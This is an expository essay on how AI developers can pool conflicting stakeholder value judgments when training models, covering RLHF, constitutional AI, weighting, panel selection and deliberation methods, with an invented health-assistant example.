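# Pooling stakeholders' value judgments for AI alignment when there are no known right answers

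## What is being pooled and why there is no answer key

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend and by standards that people can accept. In much of this work, developers ask a group of people which of two answers a chatbot should have given, or what rules it should follow, and train the system on the replies. The replies conflict, often over what is good or acceptable rather than over facts. Training requires a definite target, so someone has to combine the conflicting replies into one and decide how much each person's reply counts.

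A *stakeholder* is a person whose interests the system's behaviour affects, or someone who speaks for such people. The *panel* is the group of people whose judgments the developer pools, and each of them is a *member*. A *value judgment* is a judgment of what is better, worse, acceptable or owed, rather than of what is or will be true. *Ground truth* is an answer that someone can establish independently of the panel and use to score its members. A *weight* is the number by which the developer multiplies a member's judgment before pooling, and a *pooling rule* is the procedure that turns the weighted judgments into a collective one. For example, a weighted mean of members' ratings x₁ to xₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ, gives the collective rating (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

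Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish evaluative judgments, about which features of a case matter and how good each option is, from deontic judgments, about whether an option is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. In their example, a moderation system must decide whether to censor a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a historic image of war that shows a naked child. Suppose censoring the post scores 3 moral points and leaving it up scores 4. If any positive score makes an option permissible, both options are permissible, though leaving the post up is better. If a panel supplies only scores, the developer still doesn't know what score makes an option permissible.

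### Where panels' judgments enter training

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Annotators first rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several annotators ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, perhaps by majority. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that scores any output, and finally uses it to steer the language model towards higher-scoring outputs.

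Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into one score per option. It puts the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead gives y about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach assumes annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noisy readings of one common truth. That works tolerably where people mostly agree, but where they do not, fitting a single score is itself a pooling rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

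Panels can also supply written principles. In constitutional AI, a language model judges outputs against a list of principles, so people contribute general statements instead of verdicts on particular outputs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) distinguishes these two kinds of input and discusses how to combine either kind when people disagree. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a multi-stage process for bringing public input into training, on the ground that the values in existing models tend to reflect a limited slice of society. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and the company made some changes in response to the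 disagreements. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document mixes background values with explicit rules, and the company expects to keep revising it. Written principles do not remove the pooling problem, because somebody has to select them from what the panel said and, as Halpern and colleagues note, somebody or something must still use discretion when two of them conflict in a given case.

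The newest of these inputs is the rubric, a list of criteria for an automated grader (a model that scores another model's outputs) to apply. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, paired contested prompts with crowdsourced rubrics. Scores computed from the rubrics predicted human rankings outside the sample used to build the rubrics. Rubrics also let readers inspect and dispute the reasons for people's preferences, which a simple comparison between answers does not record.

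Pooling assumes that members have judgments to give. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) spells out the assumptions behind the usual pipeline: each person has a preference about the response, the task captures it, and pooling recovers the true signal when people differ. Critics have mostly challenged the assumption about pooling. But some replies express a weak preference that the wording of the question helped to create, and others express no preference at all, which no weighting can fix. When members find both responses perfectly acceptable but have to pick one, their picks can also look like a split over values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asks what the pooled target measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable, which it treats as a question that earlier work left open.

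### What "no ground truth" can mean

People who say that value questions have no ground truth may mean any of three things. What a weight could measure depends on which one is true.

Sometimes an answer exists but nobody can know it yet. For example, a panel asked today whether a cautious health assistant will lead to fewer missed diagnoses over five years can only guess. In such cases, a weight can measure reliability, meaning how likely the member is to be right, or how far their answer should move anyone's estimate. Reliability is meaningful even before anyone has measured it, but organisers have to estimate it from other evidence, such as the member's answers to similar questions whose answers are already known. Performance weights are based on this kind of evidence. Moral realists, who hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks, would put many value questions in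 this category too. However, the answers to those questions may stay unknown for a very long time, and no later event will settle them in a way that everybody accepts.

In other cases the answer is whatever some defined population thinks. Coyne's example is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music, which in his view depends only on community standards. A panel can then be wrong, and a larger and better survey would show the error if, for example, 70 per cent of the population finds an output offensive but only 40 per cent of the panel does. Weights can correct the panel's make-up. If a group forms 10 per cent of the population but 30 per cent of the panel, each of its members would get a third of the weight given to a member of a proportionately represented group. Weights could also reflect how well each member predicts other people's views, since Coyne allows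 that some annotators may be good at detecting what the community believes. Either way, the population has to be named first, because the right answer may well differ between "users", "adults in this country" and "people with this illness".

When there is no known right answer, the estimation target is usually the spread of opinion. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automated graders to predict the full distribution of human judgments instead of a single "gold" label, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) objects to discarding differing preference labels as annotation errors when they reflect a real plurality of values. Both are right about what the data contain, but a developer who knows that 60 per cent of people prefer X must still decide whether the system should do X.

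That decision may belong to the remaining situation, in which no answer exists independently of the procedure. Reasonable people persistently disagree, and neither the world nor a community's shared standards settles the question. A member's weight can therefore express only how much say they ought to have, not how accurate they are. The grounds for giving someone more say are how much the outcome affects them, whom they speak for, and how they came to be on the panel. Coyne describes annotators in this role as having authority, meaning that they give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, not because what they said is likely to be true. He doubts that a lone annotator has this authority, but a randomly chosen or representative group might, as a kind of "mini-legislature", provided that the developer has agreed to treat its decisions as binding.

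A developer can manufacture an answer key. Coyne reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 screened candidates partly by their agreement with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. That is fine for a matter such as tone, which the company may reasonably decide. But a weight built on such a key measures conformity with the developer, and presenting the result as the public's view misdescribes it. Agreement among the members is no better as a substitute for an answer key. It is some sign of accuracy when they are all trying to estimate the same fact, but when they are there to represent a divided population, high agreement may only mean that the organisers picked people who think alike.

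### Robinson's three ways to handle moral disagreement

Philosophers dispute which of these situations a value question falls into, and developers cannot wait for them to settle it. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) approaches the difficulty through two easy cases. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. Their disagreement is descriptive, so an AI system advising them can treat each opinion as evidence. If the cinema is already known to be closed, the system need not consider Alice's belief. In the second, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. They don't disagree about any fact, so they need a fair compromise.

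The case of Emma and Fred is harder. Emma believes that they are morally obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred believes that they are not. Both may want the holiday equally, and only if it is permissible, so different preferences do not explain the dispute. *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* (Robinson, 2021) contrasts seeking a fair compromise in such cases with seeking moral truth. The 2023 paper adds a third option, applying a moral theory.

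A *moral solution* applies a theory or a set of principles, and makes little use of who disagrees with whom and almost no use of members' weights. The developer could pick the theory it thinks is true, but this is risky and imposes one party's view. It could look for principles that everyone already shares, such as human rights, but that agreement tends not to extend to hard cases. Or it could ask what people would agree to under idealised conditions, such as John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which nobody knows their own place in society. But people can disagree about what they would choose behind the veil, and about why a hypothetical choice should bind them.

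A *compromise solution* combines the members' judgments using a procedure that aims at a fair result. Examples include voting and other methods from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Another is multi-objective optimisation, which treats the conflicting judgments as goals and tries to meet them all at once. Here, a member's weight is their share of influence over the result.

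An *epistemic solution* treats the disagreement as evidence about what is morally right. In one version, the system tries to build a coherent moral view that preserves as many of the members' judgments as possible. In another, it assigns a probability to each moral view and chooses the option with the highest expected moral value. In Robinson's example, with invented numbers, keeping the money loses 10 units of moral value if Emma is right, and donating it loses 1 unit if Fred is right. If both views are equally likely, keeping has an expected loss of 5 units and donating 0.5, so they should donate. Donating remains the better choice unless the probability of Emma's view drops below one in eleven. A small minority can therefore prevail if enough is at stake on its view, which a simple majority vote would not allow.

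In an epistemic solution, a member's weight is the strength of their testimony, which can be hard to establish. *The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) examines the conciliatory view that a person who disagrees with an epistemic peer (roughly, someone equally well placed to judge the matter) must revise their own belief. Applying this view requires knowing who the peers are. In the cinema case, everybody agrees on what would count as proof, so track records are easy to keep. Robinson observes that people in moral disagreements often don't agree even on what would count as proof.

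She finds moral solutions the weakest and does not favor either of the other two. A compromise does not guarantee that the losers accept the outcome, and an epistemic procedure can also give everyone an equal say. But voting is not a reliable way to find moral truth. If finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a poll would produce a "folk morality" about as accurate as folk physics. She concedes in a note that compromise may be the only option that makes sense if there are no moral facts.

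People can also disagree about which method to use. Members may disagree about a seat-belt law, and then about whether to settle the matter by vote. At some level, the designer has to choose a method without agreement or certainty. Robinson proposes choosing by *moral risk*, the chance of getting things morally wrong together with what would be lost. Moral risk depends heavily on the quality of the input. A vote that infers people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases may be much riskier than a search for a coherent view among moral philosophers, but with better data the vote could be less risky.

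Comparing moral risk is sensible, but judging how bad an error would be already requires a moral view, and Robinson grants that her test does not by itself favour any of the solutions. Baum and Slavkovik make a similar point against pooling in general. They argue that handing a moral question to a panel shifts the moral choices to decisions about who has standing, how the organisers elicit judgments and which rule combines them. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research group's summary of their article, reports their conclusion that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI provide neither enough evidence nor enough political legitimacy for outputs on which reasonable people disagree. Robinson also assumes, for simplicity, that everyone the decision affects gets the same weight.

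### The running example

In this invented example, a developer training a health assistant must decide what it should do when a user describes a condition and asks which treatment to take. Under policy A the assistant recommends a treatment, under policy B it lays out the options, and under policy C it refers the user to a clinician. Seven panel members rate each policy from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

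| Member | A: recommend | B: lay out options | C: refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Patient 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Patient 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Clinician 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Clinician 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Family carer | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Hospital manager | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The developer can train the assistant to follow only one of the policies, and must decide which one and how much each member's ratings should count towards the choice.

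## Separating facts from values and choosing the panel

In the running example, clinician 1 rated policy A, under which the assistant recommends a treatment, 0 out of 10. She may expect patients to end up on worse treatments, which a trial could test. Or she may think a machine should not recommend treatments however well patients do, which is a value judgment that no trial could test. Her rating doesn't show which reason she had, so a developer who multiplies it by a weight is weighting any factual prediction behind it along with any value judgment.

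*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) calls this mixture "normative-empirical conflation". In its example, Alice judges chatbot replies to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, so she prefers the replies she predicts will help. But she has no medical training and her predictions are often wrong, so her choices are a poor guide to what she wants.

Combining facts and values in a single rating can also hide agreement about values. Suppose a member rates a policy by v₁d₁ + v₂d₂, where v is how much the member values an objective and d is how much the member expects the policy to change the chance of achieving it. In an invented example, a patient and a clinician both value the user's understanding at 1 and the avoidance of harmful treatments at 3. Both expect policy A to raise the chance of understanding by 0.3. The patient expects it to raise the chance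 of avoiding harm by 0.1, but the clinician expects it to lower that chance by 0.3. The patient's rating is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the clinician's is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The two members have the same values, but their ratings average to zero, as they might if their values were opposed.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that priming people with different beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities caused a statistically significant change in their stated preferences. Two panels with identical values could therefore disagree because their members had heard different things about the assistant.

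To split a mixed question, organisers can take each reason that members give and ask what observation would settle it.

| Sub-question | Kind | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will users who get a recommendation take unsuitable treatments more often? | Forecast | Clinicians and researchers, until a trial reports |
| Will users whom the assistant refers to a clinician give up instead of going? | Forecast | The same |
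| How many avoidable harms would justify withholding a direct answer? | Value | The panel |
| Do people have a claim to a direct answer about their own body, whatever follows? | Value | The panel |
| Is a treatment "unsuitable" if the patient knowingly accepts its risks? | Mixed | The panel settles the definition, then experts count cases |

Once the question is split, organisers can use performance weights for the forecasts, though not for the value questions.

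### Why experts should not supply the values

Simon French, in *Why preference elicitation is not expert judgement*, gives a political reason for separating facts from values. For French, science covers what might happen, and values cover how much it matters if it does. Nearly all forms of decision analysis make this split. In the Bayesian form, a decision-maker takes probabilities from the evidence and utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) from their own preferences, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. This works for one person, but a society has no single set of utilities, and French thinks stakeholders differ over values far more widely than experts differ over uncertainties. He therefore considers it undemocratic and paternalistic to ask experts for society's preferences.

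French considers asking experts to predict how the public would vote. That question has a ground truth, so organisers could score the experts on it. But predicting a vote well does not entitle anyone to cast it for the voters. French regards the idea as a return to the "acceptable risk" approach to technology, which fell out of favour as public confidence in such decisions declined between the 1970s and the 1990s. He expects stakeholders to lose confidence in organisers who do not actually consult them.

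His argument concerns public decisions, and a private developer does not owe the public a vote on everything it makes. But in either case, medical training gives a clinician no special insight into how much a patient's autonomy matters. Clinicians are also stakeholders, because the assistant will change their work. They can sit on the panel as stakeholders and also supply forecasts, provided organisers ask for their value judgments and forecasts separately and keep the answers apart.

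### Cooke's division of labour

*Stakeholder Preference Elicitation* (Cooke, 2005) describes a procedure for separating facts from values. Analysts define the options and the criteria, such as cost and expected deaths for a set of coastal defence policies. Experts score every option on every criterion and may suggest changes to either. Stakeholders then see the options with their scores and say which they prefer in each pair. For the health assistant, experts would estimate how many users would take an unsuitable treatment under each policy, how many would give up on care, and how well users would understand their condition. The panel would see these estimates when comparing the policies. The estimates may be wrong, but later events can expose the errors. Cooke is also known for a separate method that weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers.

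He prefers comparisons to ratings of strength because a comparison has an observable meaning. If John prefers closing a dirty factory to keeping it open, he will vote to close it, but nobody can say what behaviour would confirm that he prefers closing it by a ratio of nine to one.

Preferences also depend on circumstances. A reasonable person might close the factory when unemployment is low and pollution high, and keep it open when unemployment is high and pollution low. Cooke holds that this pattern breaks the axioms of multi-attribute utility theory, which builds an option's value out of separate values for each criterion. That seems too strong, because a sum of separate values yields the same pattern if each further rise in pollution or unemployment matters more than the last. Either way, organisers have to state the circumstances before they ask for a preference.

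### Counting circular triads

Cooke illustrates the method with an invented panel of ten people who each make 15 comparisons among six cars. He checks for careless answers by looking for *circular triads*, sets of three options in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Six cars form 20 sets of three. In each set that isn't circular, one car beats the other two. A car with w wins is the best car in w(w − 1)/2 sets, so an analyst can count the non-circular sets from each car's wins. A panel member called Rock gave the six cars 4, 4, 1, 1, 2 and 3 wins, which makes 6 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 16 sets with a best car and leaves 4 circular triads.

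| Circular triads | Members |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pebble, Shale |
| 1 | Flint, Opal |
| 2 | Crystal, Jade |
| 3 | Ridge |
| 4 | Rock, Cliff |
| 6 | Ruby |

If there are three or more, the analysts cannot rule out by Cooke's criterion that the person answered at random. He suggests they might question Ridge, Rock, Cliff and Ruby again.

The cut-off is lenient. Someone who tossed a coin for every comparison would produce five circular triads on average, but would still pass about 12 per cent of the time, because 3,920 of the 32,768 possible sets of answers contain two or fewer. With only three options, as in the running example, there is one triad, and the coin-tosser would pass 75 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to use the test therefore needs to ask the panel to compare more than three policies.

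A high count of circular triads doesn't prove carelessness either. The member may find several options almost equally good, or may judge one pair on price and the next on comfort. A low count makes random answering unlikely, but a member who always picks the car whose name comes first in the alphabet will also have no circular triads. The count also doesn't show whether a member's values are sound or widely held. Pebble had no circular triads and preferred the Rolls to every other car, while the other nine members preferred it in only 5 of their 45 comparisons. Organisers who screened members for agreement with the rest would have dropped one of the two most consistent people on the panel.

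The analysts use a model related to Bradley-Terry to turn the comparisons into one score per car. They then fit a regression that predicts the scores from the criteria. If the fit is good, they can predict how the panel would score a new option without reconvening the panel. In the car example the fit is poor. With six cars and five coefficients to estimate, the coefficient for price is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A developer who wanted to predict a panel's verdicts on new policies this way would need the panel to compare many more policies than there are criteria.

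### Chain of Alignment

Cooke's stakeholders judge the options themselves after seeing the forecasts. Konya and colleagues instead asked the public only for objectives and left experts to work out what behaviour would achieve them. They tried this in 2024 on three kinds of mental-health conversation: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations.

About 300 Americans took part in an online discussion and submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Around ten people voted on each statement, and a statistical method predicted the missing votes. The researchers picked statements by "max-min bridging agreement", which is the agreement in whichever demographic group agreed least. GPT-4 condensed these statements into draft objectives, about seven mental-health experts revised the drafts in a workshop, and another 300 or so members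 of the public voted on the revised objectives. The researchers kept an objective if it had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the least supportive group. They call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary.

Seven experts then helped write between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation. One rule, written for the objective that the user avoids impulsive actions, tells the assistant not to offer unsolicited advice on personal decisions. Experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective, and a rule's score was the share who said "help" minus the share who said "hurt", averaged over the objectives. The rules' scores ran from 0.13 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.35. Finally, GPT-4o graded replies on how well they followed each rule, and each reply's overall score was the average of its grades, weighted by the rules' scores.

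Public support for the sets of objectives ranged from 96 to 98 per cent, and was at least 92 per cent in every group. An earlier process that asked the public about a whole policy on mental health had reached 76 per cent. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating values from forecasts explains the gain, but they ran no side-by-side comparison, and it is easy to support an objective until it conflicts with another. In non-urgent conversations, for example, the assistant should leave users feeling reassured but also keep them from forming a clinically inaccurate picture. How much accuracy to trade for reassurance is a value question. Participants ranked the objectives, but the formula averages each rule's effect over all the objectives equally, so their ranking has no influence on the final number.

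The final scores had a correlation of 0.84 with mental-health experts' own assessments of 65 replies. A reply the experts judged to serve the objectives outscored one they judged to work against them about 96 per cent of the time. This shows that the rules captured what experts think will help, but it does not show that the replies helped anyone. Weighting the rules made almost no difference to the correlation, which was 0.83 with equal weights.

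One side result supports French. When the researchers asked experts whether they personally supported a rule, the answers correlated slightly negatively (−0.17 on average) with how useful the rule proved in predicting those assessments. When they asked whether the rule would achieve the objectives, the correlation was 0.23. These correlations are weak and come from a handful of experts, but they suggest that an expert's forecast and approval differ even within the expert's own field.

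No published study appears to have tested the method outside mental health since then. OpenAI's 2026 CoVal project also scores replies against written criteria, but it took those criteria from the crowd, who may well have mixed forecasts with their values.

### How far facts and values come apart

All these procedures depend on somebody being able to separate facts from values without taking sides, and Baum and Slavkovik give a reason to doubt that anyone can. In their model of the "Napalm Girl" case, the moderation system has a list of facts about the post, including the hour of posting, the author's name, the child's nudity and the photograph's historical importance. Before anyone can score the options, someone has to decide which of those facts matter morally, and people with different moral views will decide differently. Cooke's analysts face the same problem when they choose criteria.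 If they leave out "the user feels respected", no expert will score it and no stakeholder will see it.

The vocabulary also causes problems. Words like "harm" and "unsuitable" describe something and also condemn it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* observes that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may be perfectly consistent, so a consistency check such as the triad count will not reveal that they are answering different questions.

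Defenders of the split between facts and values can reply that a partial split is still useful. Stakeholders can propose the criteria before the experts score anything, as the public did in Chain of Alignment. Organisers can also define loaded terms before anyone counts cases. If the panel agrees that a treatment is unsuitable when it leads to a hospital admission within 90 days, clinicians can forecast admissions without deciding what patients should care about. Some members will object to a policy whatever its results, and Konya and colleagues allow for this by letting the public set values that constrain how the assistant pursues its objectives. This is a convincing defence of the practice, but it doesn't make the organisers neutral, because they still choose where to draw the line and should publish where they drew it.

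The alternative is to treat experts' overall judgments as the standard, but recent evidence on this approach is discouraging. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. After they edited the model with a few examples from each expert, it matched the expert's exact score 36 per cent of the time on technical validity, 34 per cent on market size and 33 per cent on specificity. It did so only 10 per cent of the time on competitive advantage, 6 per cent on the need for the product and 4 per cent on innovativeness.

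They conclude that criteria grounded in a proposal's text are easier to align to than criteria that require outside knowledge or value judgment. However, market size, which they list among the criteria that often need outside knowledge, was one of the easiest. The difficult criteria also mix knowledge with values, so the study cannot show which one makes them difficult.

Adding the experts' written criteria to their edits lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 points. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The size of these effects is uncertain, because Lin and colleagues used a single small model and the rescoring percentages could come from as few as eight proposals. Expert-written rules did better in Chain of Alignment, but the target there was an average over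 several experts, which evens out individual quirks. It is safer for a developer to ask experts narrow questions about consequences and let the panel judge overall merit.

### Who sits on the panel

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum (not the Baum of Baum and Slavkovik) sets out three choices that designers must make before they can pool people's views: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Designers can't use the pooling process to make these choices, because it can't start until they are made. For example, women in the United States could not vote on their own standing, and first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

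Baum and Slavkovik, whose case against pooling builds on this argument, also ask whether a panel should decide a given matter at all. The economist Amartya Sen's "liberalism" condition reserves some decisions for individuals. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block it, and a collective verdict on what is acceptable would override that preference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a related proposal, "personalisation within bounds", in which users adjust a model to their taste within a community's rules. In the running example, each user could choose between seeing the options and getting a referral. The panel would then have to decide only whether the assistant may recommend treatments.

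Deciding who has standing on the remaining questions is harder than it looks. Seth Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. The car may learn to go fast, which suits the occupants but causes pollution for everyone else, who had no say. Organisers usually leave out children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity. Future people and animals can take part only through proxies, who try to say what the absent party would want. The family carer in the running example might speak for carers or for a patient who is too ill to answer, and organisers need to tell the carer which they want.

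The reason for consulting people affects who belongs on the panel. Seth Baum distinguishes a procedural reason, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, from the "wise crowd" reason, that groups reach better results. On value questions, the wise-crowd reason requires a standard of "better", and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular. So a developer who picks members for their good moral judgment has already taken a moral position. If the reason is procedural, the developer needs to know only whom the decision affects and how much.

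Organisers can draw a random sample or reserve seats for affected groups. A random sample is better for estimating what a population thinks. If opinion divides evenly, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a sample of 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. But a group that makes up only 5 per cent of the population will have about 15 people in a sample of 300, with a margin of 25 points on their views, and a random panel of seven will have no member from that group about 70 per cent of the time. Reserved seats ensure that such groups are represented, but the panel's overall percentages then don't estimate the population's views unless the organisers reweight them.

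No general formula gives the right number of members. The margins above apply to surveys, where members answer alone. A panel that represents affected groups needs enough members from each group to show how views differ within it, so one patient or one clinician is too few. When members are weighted equally, the number of seats also sets each group's weight, without anyone deciding what that weight should be. For example, a panel of three patients, two clinicians, a carer and a manager gives patients three sevenths of the total weight.

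Adding members to a panel does not correct a skewed sample. Konya and colleagues matched their participants to American adults on gender, age and political party, but 29 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10 per cent in a 2023 national survey. Their bridging rule gave every demographic group they measured something close to a veto. They grouped people by age, religion, income and other traits, but not by experience of mental illness, so the people most affected had no such protection.

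People who stand to gain from the result also have a motive to influence the views being pooled. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Seth Baum, 2024) describes the manipulation of society's values as an overlooked threat to AI systems that follow them. Combining several methods of consultation makes the process harder for interested parties to control. French considers workshops, citizen juries, web forums and opinion polls each questionable alone, but finds a combination of several more democratic than asking experts. A developer could poll a random sample of people to learn how opinion divides and convene a smaller panel with reserved seats to work through the conflicts.

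### How to put the question

The format of a question can change a panel's answer even when its members stay the same. People sometimes choose A over B in a direct comparison and then give B the higher rating. They also respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". Observing people's behaviour instead of asking them can also reverse the result. Seth Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her questionnaire answers would save energy. Either method could plausibly reveal her true view, so a designer who picks one makes an ethical choice on her behalf.

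Each format also has limits. Ratings record how strongly members feel, but one member's 8 may be another's 6. Comparisons avoid that problem and allow the triad count, but they lose strength of feeling and force a choice on members who find both options acceptable. Written objectives and rules cover cases the panel hasn't seen, but they are vague where two of them conflict. For the health assistant, comparisons between policies would reveal more if every member had the same expert estimates, could answer "either is fine" or "no view", and was asked separately about values the estimates don't cover.

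Organisers can also repeat a few questions to check whether members answer consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes an annotator who rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 out of 100 for harm, and rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7 per cent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Rewording a question tests sensitivity to framing, repeating it weeks later tests stability, and reversing the order of the options tests whether members pick whichever comes first.

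It is less clear what to do with members who fail. In the same dataset, removing the most inconsistent annotators (giving them a weight of zero) reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half rated content as 13 points more harmful on average. This may be partly because someone who rates everything 100 can never be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency may therefore favour members with extreme and simple views over those who find the cases difficult. Cooke's remedy of asking the member again carries less of that risk.

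## Having the panel deliberate

In the procedures described so far, most members answer alone. Before pooling the answers, organisers can also let members exchange reasons and revise their answers. This can change members' ratings and produce new policies, which weighting the original answers cannot do. Suppose clinician 1, who rated policy A (recommend a treatment) 0 out of 10, explains that users often forget to mention other medicines they take. Patient 1 then suggests that the assistant ask about those first. Clinician 1 might raise her rating to 4, and the panel would have a fourth policy to consider.

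*Collective Constitutional AI* traces the two approaches to different schools of democratic thought: social choice theory and deliberative theory, which emphasises weighing arguments in discussion. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use social choice theory in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, but accept that consulting everyone an AI system affects will usually require some deliberation, because few of those people are experts in machine learning.

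### Four ways to run the discussion

| Procedure | What members see | When they can revise | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Other members' answers without names, sometimes with reasons | After each round | Answers stop changing, or the planned rounds run out |
| IDEA | Other members' answers, then an open discussion | Once, after the discussion | A formula combines the final private answers |
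| Citizens' assembly | Briefings, expert testimony and one another | Throughout | Usually a vote on recommendations |
| Mediation by a language model | Group statements drafted by the model | After the first winning draft | A ranked vote among the drafts |

In a Delphi exercise, a facilitator sends every member the same questionnaire, then sends back a summary of the answers without names. Members answer again, and the cycle repeats. The original aim was consensus within a few rounds, but many organisers now accept that some disagreement will remain. *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher et al., 2026) describes the rounds as continuing until answers stabilise, and notes that coordinating so many rounds can take a lot of resources. Anonymity lets a patient contradict a hospital manager without either knowing who the other is. However, members can't ask each other what they meant. Two of them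 could disagree for three rounds about whether the assistant should "recommend" treatments because only one of them takes the word to include ranking the options.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds conversation to Delphi. As Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, each member first studies the question and answers it alone. For a probability question, the member gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, in that order, so that the best estimate does not anchor the bounds. The facilitator then shows everyone the answers, and the group discusses its differences online or in person. Finally, each member gives a second, anonymous estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organisers combine these estimates using their chosen formula.

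IDEA's designers built it for factual questions, but a developer could use the same sequence for values. The seven members would rate the three policies privately, discuss their reasons, and then rate the policies privately again. Chiang and colleagues interviewed ten people who evaluate language models in teams and found some demand for the private first step. One wanted some time for "self-reflection" before working in a group.

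A citizens' assembly brings together a small, randomly selected group that reflects the wider population. Its members usually hear from experts, discuss the issue in small groups with facilitators, and vote on recommendations, which need a level of support fixed in advance to pass. France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies to help make national decisions. An assembly gives members far more time to learn than a Delphi exercise does, but members know who is speaking and may defer to confident people.

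Mediation by a language model borrows from "caucus mediation", in which a mediator meets each party privately before proposing something they might all accept. The members never have to speak to one another. They write to the model, it drafts a statement for the group, and they criticise the draft.

### What discussion does to factual judgments

Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Participants worked in groups of about ten and estimated the probability of events such as the Turkish government releasing the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. The test covered 155 questions over four years, and 150 people answered at least one of them both before and after discussion.

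The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on both possible outcomes and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). For example, if someone raises their forecast for an event from 60 per cent to 80 per cent after the discussion, and the event happens, their score improves from 0.32 to 0.08. Most participants' average scores improved after discussion. People who posted more comments and sources, or read more of what others posted, tended to have better scores.

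This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the discussion caused the improvement. The study had no control group that answered twice without a discussion, so reconsidering the question may have been enough. Better forecasters may also have been more eager to take part. The researchers mention the missing control group, and add that the team that won the tournament also found that structured discussion improved its forecasts.

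Participants also became more confident, giving narrower ranges around their estimates. But confidence was not reliably related to accuracy, and the most active participants were not significantly more confident than the rest. Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's ranges made participants more confident, regardless of the discussion. Reviews of Delphi similarly warn that members' answers can converge over several rounds without becoming more accurate, and that improvement seems to depend on members seeing reasons as well as numbers. On a value question, organisers would see the same growing confidence and convergence but have no outcome to check them against.

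### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything a constitution couldn't affect, which left 275 statements. Participants read one another's statements but did not discuss them, so the process resembled a survey that respondents helped write.

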